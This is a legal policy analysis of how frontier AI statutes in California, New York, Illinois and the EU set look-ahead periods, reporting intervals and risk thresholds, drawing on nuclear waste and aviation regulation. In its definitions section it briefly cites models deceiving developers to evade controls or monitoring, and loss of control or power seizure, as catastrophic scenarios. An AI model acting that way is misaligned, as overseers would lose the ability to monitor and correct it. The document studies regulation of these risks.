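# Setting time frames in legal duties on catastrophic AI risk

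## Which duties exist and what time has to do with them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to look for ways those models could cause mass casualties or enormous damage, write down how they plan to prevent it, and report to the public or to an authority. Lawyers usually call these frontier AI laws, because the industry calls the most advanced models "frontier" models. The harm may come next year, decades from now or never, so whoever drafts such a law has to decide how far ahead a developer must look, how often it must report, how fast it must react to an accident, how long it stays bound, and when someone must review the rule. The three state legislatures have specified some of these times to the hour but have left one unspecified.

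### The four regimes

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December after negotiating changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that takes much of its wording from California's law. Illinois came third, with SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues'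 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three statutes share the same core regulatory template, so a description of who is bound by one nearly fits the others. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Firms that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not covered, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*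 (2026) explains for New York.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report certain incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a written safety framework, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. Incident reports and these confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois, where incident reports also go to the attorney general. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners and contacts. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

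The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The transparency report duty has no separate start date. Read literally, the Act therefore requires a large developer in 2027 to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will probably cause no problems in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

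The European Union's AI Act binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice offers providers a way to show that they comply with the Act, though adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This report refers to the Code's safety and security chapter as the EU Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Signatories give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, their safety frameworks, a report on each model before it reaches the market, and reports of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts disclosure to the public in California with disclosure to regulators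 in Europe. That is right about the emphasis, but signatories also commit to publishing summaries where necessary, and California keeps its in-house risk summaries confidential.

| Regime | Who is bound | Who receives the reports | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Public; Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
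| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research exempt | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same two groups | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
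| EU AI Act, with the voluntary EU Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Federal law could still change the American entries. It can override state law ("pre-emption"), and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it is pre-empted. No federal statute had pre-empted it by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal measures that existed instead: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act,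 would bar states from adding their own duties for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits or openness about risk, which make up most of the three state laws. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to replace that bar with a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Her office had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress anyway.

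### What the legal texts mean by their terms

All three states define "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

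The statutes cover harm that may take a long time to arrive, but the words "single incident" require it to be sudden when it does. Suppose a model commits a hundred thousand small frauds over ten years and the losses reach $1 billion. That is probably not a catastrophic risk under the definition, because no one incident is large enough.

A "frontier AI framework" is the developer's set of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The California Legislature listed ten topics for it, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the security of unreleased models. A "critical safety incident" is one of four events. Three require harm to have occurred: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic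 risk that has materialized. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state laws use the term "internal use" throughout, but none of them defines it. To "deploy" a model under these laws is to make it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. From this it seems safe to infer that internal use means the developer's own use of the model, before release or without any release. On that reading, some of the duties apply well before the public first hears of a model.

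The European term is wider. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes this as risks from the most advanced models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the hundred thousand frauds might well qualify.

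### Five time elements, of which SB 53 has four

A safety duty has five time frames, and a drafter can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right. SB 53 has an example of each except the first.

The look-ahead period is the span of future time that a risk assessment must cover. SB 53 has none. Developers must review their framework once a year and publish a material change within 30 days. The Act also sets periods for filing summaries, reporting incidents, keeping records, and giving notices and updates to employees who report dangers. None of the periods it sets for developers determines how far in the future a harm can fall and still count in the assessment. The closest the Act comes is the word "foreseeable" in its definition of catastrophic risk, which limits what a developer could be expected to know but sets no date. On its face, the definition allows an assessment of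 the next six months or of the next twenty years. New York and Illinois copied the definition, including this gap. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months when they check whether their framework is adequate.

The reporting interval is the time between two regular reports or assessments. In California, a large developer sends its summary of internal-use risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies. People confuse the reporting interval with the look-ahead period more often than they confuse any other two elements, but the two are independent. A company could report four times a year and consider only the coming quarter each time.

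An event deadline runs from when something happens or is discovered. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Duration is how long a developer stays bound by a duty. SB 53 sets a fixed number of years for only one duty, which requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years. The other duties last as long as the developer has the status that triggers them. For example, a company whose revenue drops below $500 million no longer has the large developer's duties the following year, even if its models are still in use.

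The last element is the review point, a date or condition at which somebody must re-examine the rule itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk" or the intervals and deadlines, and the department can only recommend changes.

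### Why time is harder here than in ordinary safety law

Regulators can set inspection dates for boilers or lorries using accident records, which show roughly how often the machines fail and after how many years. For catastrophes caused by AI models there may be no such record, and its absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year, the chance of ten years passing without it is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Ten years without the harm would therefore be likely whether the annual risk was 1 per cent or zero.

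In the recitals to the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment, and ask signatories to extrapolate from current rates of adoption and the trajectory of research. They also note that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company realises anything has gone wrong. A duty to keep records therefore has to start before an incident occurs.

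Unlike a boiler, which changes little in the five years after it is certified, a model can change in risk after release even if nobody modifies it. Its effects depend partly on the software around it and the computing power available when it runs, and safeguards that worked at launch may stop working. The California Legislature found the frontier to be "rapidly evolving" and expected that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need their own law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objecting to a federal proposal to pre-empt state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia has an interest in protecting his own state bill, but few people in the field would disagree with that statement.

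Harm may be slow to appear, so an assessment of risk needs to look far ahead. But the technology changes within months, so any long-range assessment soon becomes unreliable. A law can address the first problem with a long look-ahead period and the second with a short reporting interval, which is a good practical reason to keep the period and the interval separate.

The risk from a model may also outlast the company that developed it. Developers merge, fail, sell their models or lose interest, but copies of a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run it) can remain on other people's machines. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes hands, while SB 53 has no provision on transfer. Under the EU Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories maintain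 their security measures for a model until they securely delete its parameters or the parameters are publicly available for download. Ending the measures at public release makes sense for security, since there is nothing left to guard, but after that point no developer can recall the model.

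## Choosing how far ahead a developer must look

Developers cannot recall parameters once they are published, so the assessment before release has to cover what people might do with the copies for years afterwards. But predictions of what AI will be able to do in ten years are mostly guesses. Drafters have handled this problem in at least five ways, some in AI law and some in company reporting, and I would not copy any of them unchanged.

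Before choosing the length of a time frame, a drafter has to decide whether it limits which events involving the model a company must consider or when the resulting harm occurs. Suppose a company releases a model to paying customers in March 2027, a thief copies the parameters that November, and somebody uses the stolen copy in an attack in 2031. If the law requires the company to consider everything that may happen to the model in the 12 months after release, no matter when the harm follows, the company has to consider the theft and therefore the attack. It can leave out both if the law covers only harm that occurs within those 12 months.

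| Approach | Sample wording for an AI statute |
|---|---|
| No stated period | "any foreseeable and material risk" |
| Fixed period | "risks from the development and use of the model over the next 12 months, whenever the harm may occur" |
| Capability forecast | "the date or range of dates by which the developer expects a model to pass the next capability threshold, with reasons" |
| Bands | "risks in the short term (up to 1 year), medium term (1 to 5 years) and long term (over 5 years)" |
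| Period the developer chooses | "risks over a period that the developer selects, with its reasons for selecting it" |

### Leaving the period open

The three state laws use the word "foreseeable" instead of setting a time period. The word comes from negligence law, where courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. That test only indirectly limits how far ahead a developer must look, because people know less about the distant future than about the next few months.

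An open standard has the advantage of adapting as knowledge grows. If researchers show next year that a certain kind of model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, that risk becomes foreseeable at once, without any legislature amending the law. A developer also cannot escape the duty by arguing that the harm will arrive a month after some cut-off date.

Nobody can tell in advance whether an assessment looks far enough ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, describes how experts disagree about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some think these risks are decades away, while others expect society-scale harm within months. A developer can therefore cite respected experts whether it assesses the next six months or the next twenty years. After a disaster, hindsight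 makes almost anything look foreseeable. So the standard is lenient while the developer is writing its assessment and becomes harsh only once people have died, which is too late for a duty meant to prevent deaths.

As a side effect, California's SB 53 also gives large developers a mild incentive not to specify how far ahead they look. The law binds them to their own frameworks, so a company that writes in its framework that it assesses risks over three years presumably has to do so, while a company that mentions no period has made no such commitment. In practice, each developer can choose its own period, or none, without giving reasons.

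A developer that publishes a long-range forecast probably runs little legal risk if the forecast turns out wrong. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Fixing a number of months

The clearest fixed period in AI regulation is the EU Code's 12 months for checking whether a framework is adequate. That period applies to what happens to the models, but the measure sets no date by which the harm must occur, so the attack in 2031 would still count under its wording. A signatory that treated the 12 months as a limit on when the harm could occur would probably be reading the measure too narrowly, especially since signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

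A shorter period applies to the report on each model. In it, signatories describe the techniques and assets they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months, how later and more capable versions may differ, and what new safeguards they plan. They must also act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will stop being acceptable "soon", which the Code does not define.

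A supervisor can easily check a fixed period by looking in the assessment for the company's plans for the coming year. A company also knows a good deal about its coming year, such as which training runs it has scheduled and how much computing power it has ordered. However, the recitals do not explain why the period is 12 months rather than 24, and any fixed period leaves out whatever happens just after it ends. Suppose a developer begins an 18-month programme to build a model that can run long research projects alone. The last six months, when the dangerous abilities would most likely appear, fall outside the first assessment. The next annual assessment will cover them, but by then the company will have spent most of the money and will find it harder to stop.

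### Forecasting the next capability level

The EU Code partly makes up for this by also setting a look-ahead period that depends on when a model is expected to become more dangerous.

Samwald and colleagues based this on "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that a developer defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a developer might write that it sees a 20 per cent chance of passing the tier by the middle of 2027 and a 70 per cent chance by the end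 of 2028, and explain which trends in computing power led it to those figures.

The Code's recital on precaution supports this kind of forecasting by calling for extrapolation from current trends. It implies that a developer should not leave a risk off its list merely because no current model poses it. But the recital concerns identifying risks, which is the first step, and does not require a developer to treat every extrapolated risk as unacceptable. Because it is a recital, it guides how people read the commitments but does not add a new one. Extrapolation also works badly in the case that worries people most, a sudden jump that the earlier trend did not indicate.

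Companies were making looser forecasts of this kind before the Code existed. Bommasani and Singer's group collected several from early 2025. In February, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need "ASL-3" safeguards, its stricter set for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May it added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google thought that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the next few months might reach its critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biology "in the near future", which is hard to score. All of these forecasts covered either a matter of months or a single model, so they are some evidence that developers can forecast the next step in capabilities but not that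 they can forecast further ahead.

Another benefit of dated forecasts is that people can later compare them with what happened. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose models keep crossing tiers earlier than it predicted should therefore widen its margin.

The method has two serious gaps. It estimates when a capability will appear rather than when it will cause harm, and a criminal group might need another three years to exploit it. Each developer also defines its own tiers, so a company with only a few widely spaced tiers can truthfully report that the next one is far away. A range such as "between 2027 and 2040" might even comply if the company justified it, although it wouldn't help anyone plan.

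### Bands and self-chosen periods

Company reporting law offers two more models. Neither of them concerns AI.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards govern how companies report on environmental and social matters. The general standard, ESRS 1, divides the future into three bands. In the 2023 text, the short term is the company's financial reporting period, normally a year. The medium term runs from the end of that period to five years, and the long term is anything beyond that. A company can use different bands if its industry calls for them, but it has to disclose that it has done so.

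The European Commission adopted a revised version of the standards on 3 July 2026, and companies must use it for reporting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2027, according to Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting network. The Commission also allows companies to use it for the 2026 financial year, so reports for 2026 may follow different versions. Dcycle (2026), a software vendor, gives 10 November 2026 as the date the revised version entered into force. A drafter who wants to borrow the bands should take the wording from the revised standard.

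Time bands stop a company from leaving the distant future blank, and they let it use different evidence for each period, such as budgets and test results in the first band and scenarios in the last. The last band is the weak point because it has no end. "More than five years" could mean six years or sixty, and a company can fill the band with statements general enough to suit any of its competitors. The boundaries would also need to change for AI. A medium term that ends at five years makes sense for a cement works, but the capabilities of frontier models change so much in that time that the band would cover several generations of them. Boundaries at one, three and ten years would probably work better.

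Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, each company chooses the period. In what is usually called the viability statement, the board of a listed company explains how it has assessed the company's prospects, over what period, and why it considers that period appropriate. The board also states whether it reasonably expects the company to keep operating and pay its debts over that period. Like the rest of the code, this provision is "comply or explain", so a company can depart from it if it gives its reasons.

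SB 53 lacks the duty to explain. That duty lets a mining company and a clothing retailer choose different periods and lets shareholders challenge either choice. But boards commonly choose three years, often because their business plan covers three years, which has little to do with how long the risks last. AI developers would be similarly tempted to copy the period from their product roadmap, and they would have less reason to resist. The viability statement is about dangers to the company, and its own shareholders read it, but most of the people whom an engineered pathogen would kill own no shares in the developer. If a legislature lets developers choose, it should at least set a minimum period.

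### How a court struck down 10,000 years

In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a look-ahead period that the agency had chosen and defended in detail. The case concerned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site Congress allowed the government to study for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Nuclear lawyers call the look-ahead period a "compliance period", meaning the time over which the operator must show, with computer models, that the waste will not expose people to more than a set dose of radiation.

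In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy reported that it had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years "or any other value". The rock would stay stable for about a million years, and modellers could assess most of the site's physical behaviour over that time. The highest doses might not reach people for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The Academy therefore recommended testing the site at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology would still be stable then. It added that the choice also had policy aspects, which it had not addressed.

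The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Under its 2001 rule, a hypothetical neighbour of the site could receive no more than 15 millirem a year during that time. (The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) For later times, the Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the peak dose, but no limit applied to it. The EPA chose this period partly because it already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, and so did many programmes abroad. A shorter period also put more emphasis on the design of the repository, which people can control. Above all, the agency doubted that projections over hundreds of thousands of years were reliable enough to regulate by. The Department of Energy agreed, and called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

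Nevada and several environmental groups sued. The EPA questioned whether they had standing, which requires an injury close enough to justify a lawsuit. One member, Ed Goedhart, lived eighteen miles from the mountain, and radiation might not reach his groundwater for thousands of years. The judges still held that his injury was "actual or imminent" because the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste next to his community.

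The judges then struck down the compliance period. They accepted that "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous and left the agency some freedom, but held that no reasonable reading allowed the EPA to choose the one number the Academy had expressly rejected. The EPA had also required a calculation of later doses, but this was not enough, because the Academy had recommended a compliance test and the agency had set no limit for those doses to meet. The judges added that if the agency had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns, "this might be a very different case".

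The judges held that the 10,000-year period contradicted the advice Congress had told the agency to follow. They did not hold that it was too short, and they never reached Nevada's second argument, that the period was arbitrary in itself. The three state AI laws don't tie the look-ahead period to any scientific body's findings, so a challenger could not argue that the period contradicts them. A legislature that required the period to follow such findings would give the scientists considerable power over the number. It might give them more today than in 2004, because the Supreme Court has since ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

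The replacement came four years later. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then until one million years. The agency had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period. It set a looser limit for that period because it thought nobody could be as confident in a projection over a million years as in one over 10,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) then brought the licensing rules into line.

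The agency also narrowed what the modellers had to predict. They could ignore any event with less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring per year. An event at that cut-off has about a 1 per cent chance of happening over a million years. They could model the climate as constant after 10,000 years. The neighbour in the model lives as people in Amargosa Valley do now, and under the 2001 rule the modellers had to assume that society and technology would not change.

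The comparison with AI fails on that last assumption. The Academy linked the compliance period to when the risk peaks and how long the system stays predictable. At Yucca Mountain both times were very long, because rock and radioactive decay change slowly. The Academy thought that people could extrapolate human activity for only decades or, at most, a few hundred years, and the regulators got round this by assuming it would stay constant. Nobody assessing AI can do that, because changes in the technology and in how people use it produce the risk. The Academy's two questions are still the right ones to ask about AI, but the risk may well peak after the predictable period ends, in which case no single number of years is correct.

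### Thirty years for federal agencies

Congress has already asked the government, rather than developers, to look far ahead at risks that include AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, together with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to report on risks that could seriously set back human civilisation or end it. Its list of threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

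The Act requires the report to include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The report must also forecast whether and why the risk will change significantly over the next 10 years. A new report is due every 10 years, so the 30-year estimates in three successive reports should eventually cover any given year. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment at RAND, a research institute.

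A developer could not simply adopt the Act's 30-year period, because the Act's threshold is harm to civilisation at the global scale, far above the 50 deaths in the state laws, and nobody has to pass a test or stop a project because of the result. The Act's two requirements for dealing with ignorance are more useful to a drafter, and a developer could meet both today. Experts estimate the risk from each specific threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The Secretary must also explain what limits the assessment and how further research or new powers might overcome those limits.

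### Harm that builds up

A longer period will not help if the definition of harm excludes harm that builds up slowly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt, such as an uncontrolled system seizing power. An "accumulative" one results from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption, which weaken a society's ability to recover until an ordinary shock causes a collapse.

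The state laws cover only the decisive kind, because the deaths or losses must arise from "a single incident". Imagine that over fifteen years electricity companies hand the running of their networks to AI models, and the engineers who could run the networks by hand retire. A storm then cuts the power for a month and hundreds of people die. This is a single incident, but the storm caused it, and no model helped with a weapon, escaped control or committed anything like a crime. The storm was deadly because the network had been weakened, but the definition gives a developer no reason to assess that weakening, however far ahead the developer looks.

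A longer look-ahead period does change what a developer must consider when an attack is sudden but its preparation is slow. If a model gives expert-level help to a group that spends four years making a pathogen and releases it once, the release is one incident and the definition covers it.

The EU Code is wider. It lists features that can mark a risk as systemic, including the ability to set off chain reactions and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. But signatories have to assess only four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They consider slower risks when they draw up their own lists, so whether those risks are assessed depends largely on how willing a company is to identify them.

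A company that monitors harm may still miss a gradual increase if it compares each year only with the last. Suppose losses from AI-assisted fraud rise by 5 per cent a year and the company treats any rise below 10 per cent as immaterial. It will never find a material change, even though losses double in about 14 years. A simple remedy is to require developers to compare each assessment with a fixed starting year as well as with the previous assessment.

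### Speculation and slow preparation

Many people object to long look-ahead periods because they think the results would be fiction. The EPA made a version of this argument about Yucca Mountain, saying that a projection isn't meaningful just because a model can produce it. The argument is stronger for AI, where forecasts can't rely on anything like the physics of radioactive decay. A 20-year assessment might consist of scenarios that nobody can test, and a company could use them to look diligent.

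A related worry is that a safety team that spends months on scenarios for 2045 will have less time for present risks. The California report, following an international review of AI safety, lists scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and breaches of privacy among the harms with clear evidence. It puts biological attacks and loss of control in a separate group, for which the evidence is growing but still unclear.

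This second worry applies less to the state laws. They deal only with catastrophic risk, so a longer period would mostly take time from shorter-range work on catastrophes, and developers' duties on privacy or bias come from other laws. The worry applies more to the EU Code, where the same assessment can cover both groups. There seems to be little evidence about how much effort a longer period would divert.

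On the other side, Bommasani and colleagues argue that good policy can rest on prediction as well as on harm that people have already seen. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. This is an easy case, though, because physicists understood the weapon well enough to calculate its effects, and we have no comparable theory for predicting which abilities the next model will have. Their historical examples are more persuasive. Oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, and the energy industry had documented the risks of climate change in files the public did not have. A duty to publish that long-range analysis would have been useful even though nobody could yet test it.

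The best argument against a short look-ahead period is that safeguards take time to build. If a developer needs 18 months to secure its data centres against a foreign intelligence service but looks only 12 months ahead, it can discover the need for that security six months too late. The period should therefore be at least as long as the slowest safeguard takes to put in place. A regulator could ask each developer how long that is.

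How much further a developer should have to look depends on whether it can withdraw the model. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can withdraw it quickly, so a modest period is enough as long as it keeps monitoring the model. But once a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot recall the copies, so it should have to consider at least the period in which they will remain useful.

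A legislature could require a company to assess in detail the development and use it expects over the next 12 months, or over the time its slowest safeguard takes to put in place if that is longer. The assessment would cover any resulting harm, whenever it might occur. For any step the company could not undo, the legislature could require a second assessment covering perhaps ten years, using ranges and scenarios, giving reasons and explaining what the company does not know. The choice of ten years would be a political judgement, and the legislature should say so. It should also specify what happens if the results of the long-range assessment are bad, even if the company only has to publish them. The EPA required a calculation of the peak dose at Yucca Mountain but set no limit on the result, and the judges gave the agency no credit for the calculation.

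## Turning a long-term risk into something that can be measured

A legislature that wants to cap the risk found in a long-range assessment has to set a maximum probability of harm and the period it covers. Without a period, a developer that reports a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could mean 1 per cent this year or 1 per cent before 2100, and the first is a many times higher annual risk. The three state laws define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds for the severity of harm, but they set no probability or period, and describe likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

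### Annual hazard and cumulative risk

The annual hazard is the probability that the harm occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. If the hazard is p every year, the chance of going one year without the harm is 1 − p, and the chance of going T years without it is (1 − p)^T. The cumulative risk, the chance that the harm occurs at some point in those T years, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^T.

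An annual hazard of 1 per cent gives a cumulative risk of 9.6 per cent over 10 years, 26 per cent over 30 and 63 per cent over 100. A legislature that wanted to keep the cumulative risk below 1 per cent over 30 years would have to hold the annual hazard to about 1 in 3,000.

There is little reason to expect the hazard from AI to stay constant, because models and their uses change every few months, although a constant hazard makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year.

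| Look-ahead period | Cumulative risk, constant hazard of 1% | Cumulative risk, hazard of 0.1% doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 6 years | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 72% |

If the law allowed a total risk of 1 per cent over the look-ahead period, the developer with the doubling hazard would pass with a period of one or three years but fail with five. The constant hazard also looks more dangerous than the doubling hazard when the assessment covers five years, but less dangerous when it covers six.

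Nobody knows whether the hazard from AI doubles each year, and it could not do so for long, because it would pass 100 per cent in the eleventh year. The hazard might also fall. A new model may be most dangerous just after release, before defenders have repaired the weaknesses it can find. If the hazard then started at 2 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 4 per cent. A single average does not show how the hazard changes over time, so a developer should report its estimate for each year or group of years.

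### Limits per reactor-year and per flight-hour

Nuclear regulators state their limits per reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main figures: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Under *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, its guide for operators who want to change the terms of a plant's licence, the NRC normally considers a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. It considers an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total chance of core damage stays below 1 in 10,000 a year, and it would not normally consider a larger increase.

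The NRC uses core damage as a surrogate for its public health goals because engineers can calculate it more easily than they can calculate deaths. Core damage does not itself kill anybody outside the plant. Limiting it began as a subsidiary goal, and in 1996 the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended making it a fundamental one, according to a 2000 NRC paper.

The unit to which a limit applies also determines who is responsible for the total risk. If a country has 100 reactors and each is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country is about 1 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over 30 years, even though every operator has complied. A limit per AI model would let risk add up in the same way, and would allow a developer more total risk the more models it released. A limit on each developer's total risk across all its models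 would make more sense, but the regulator would still have to monitor the total across developers.

Aviation regulators measure risk per hour of flight because that is when passengers are exposed. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, any failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per flight-hour. Engineers calculate this average by estimating how many times the failure will occur over the operating life of every aircraft of that type, then dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a type flies a total of 100 million hours, a failure at the limit has roughly a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. The limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, so an aircraft with many possible failures of this kind has a higher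 total risk.

Neither regulator relies on the number alone. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient. The NRC describes the lines between its bands as "intentionally blurry". Both leave room for engineering judgement because the calculations are uncertain, even with decades of data on pumps and valves.

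The outside events that engineers must consider under the aviation guidance include bird strikes, lightning and ice, but exclude sabotage and other deliberate acts. This limits how much AI law can borrow from the guidance, because much of what the AI laws cover is deliberate. An attacker who meets a safeguard will try something else, so past failure rates are less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting accidents.

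### Proposals for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies define risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much in terms of likelihood and severity. Companies would use these to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do that makes it too dangerous without further safeguards. They would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Koessler and colleagues see risk thresholds as better in principle but think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

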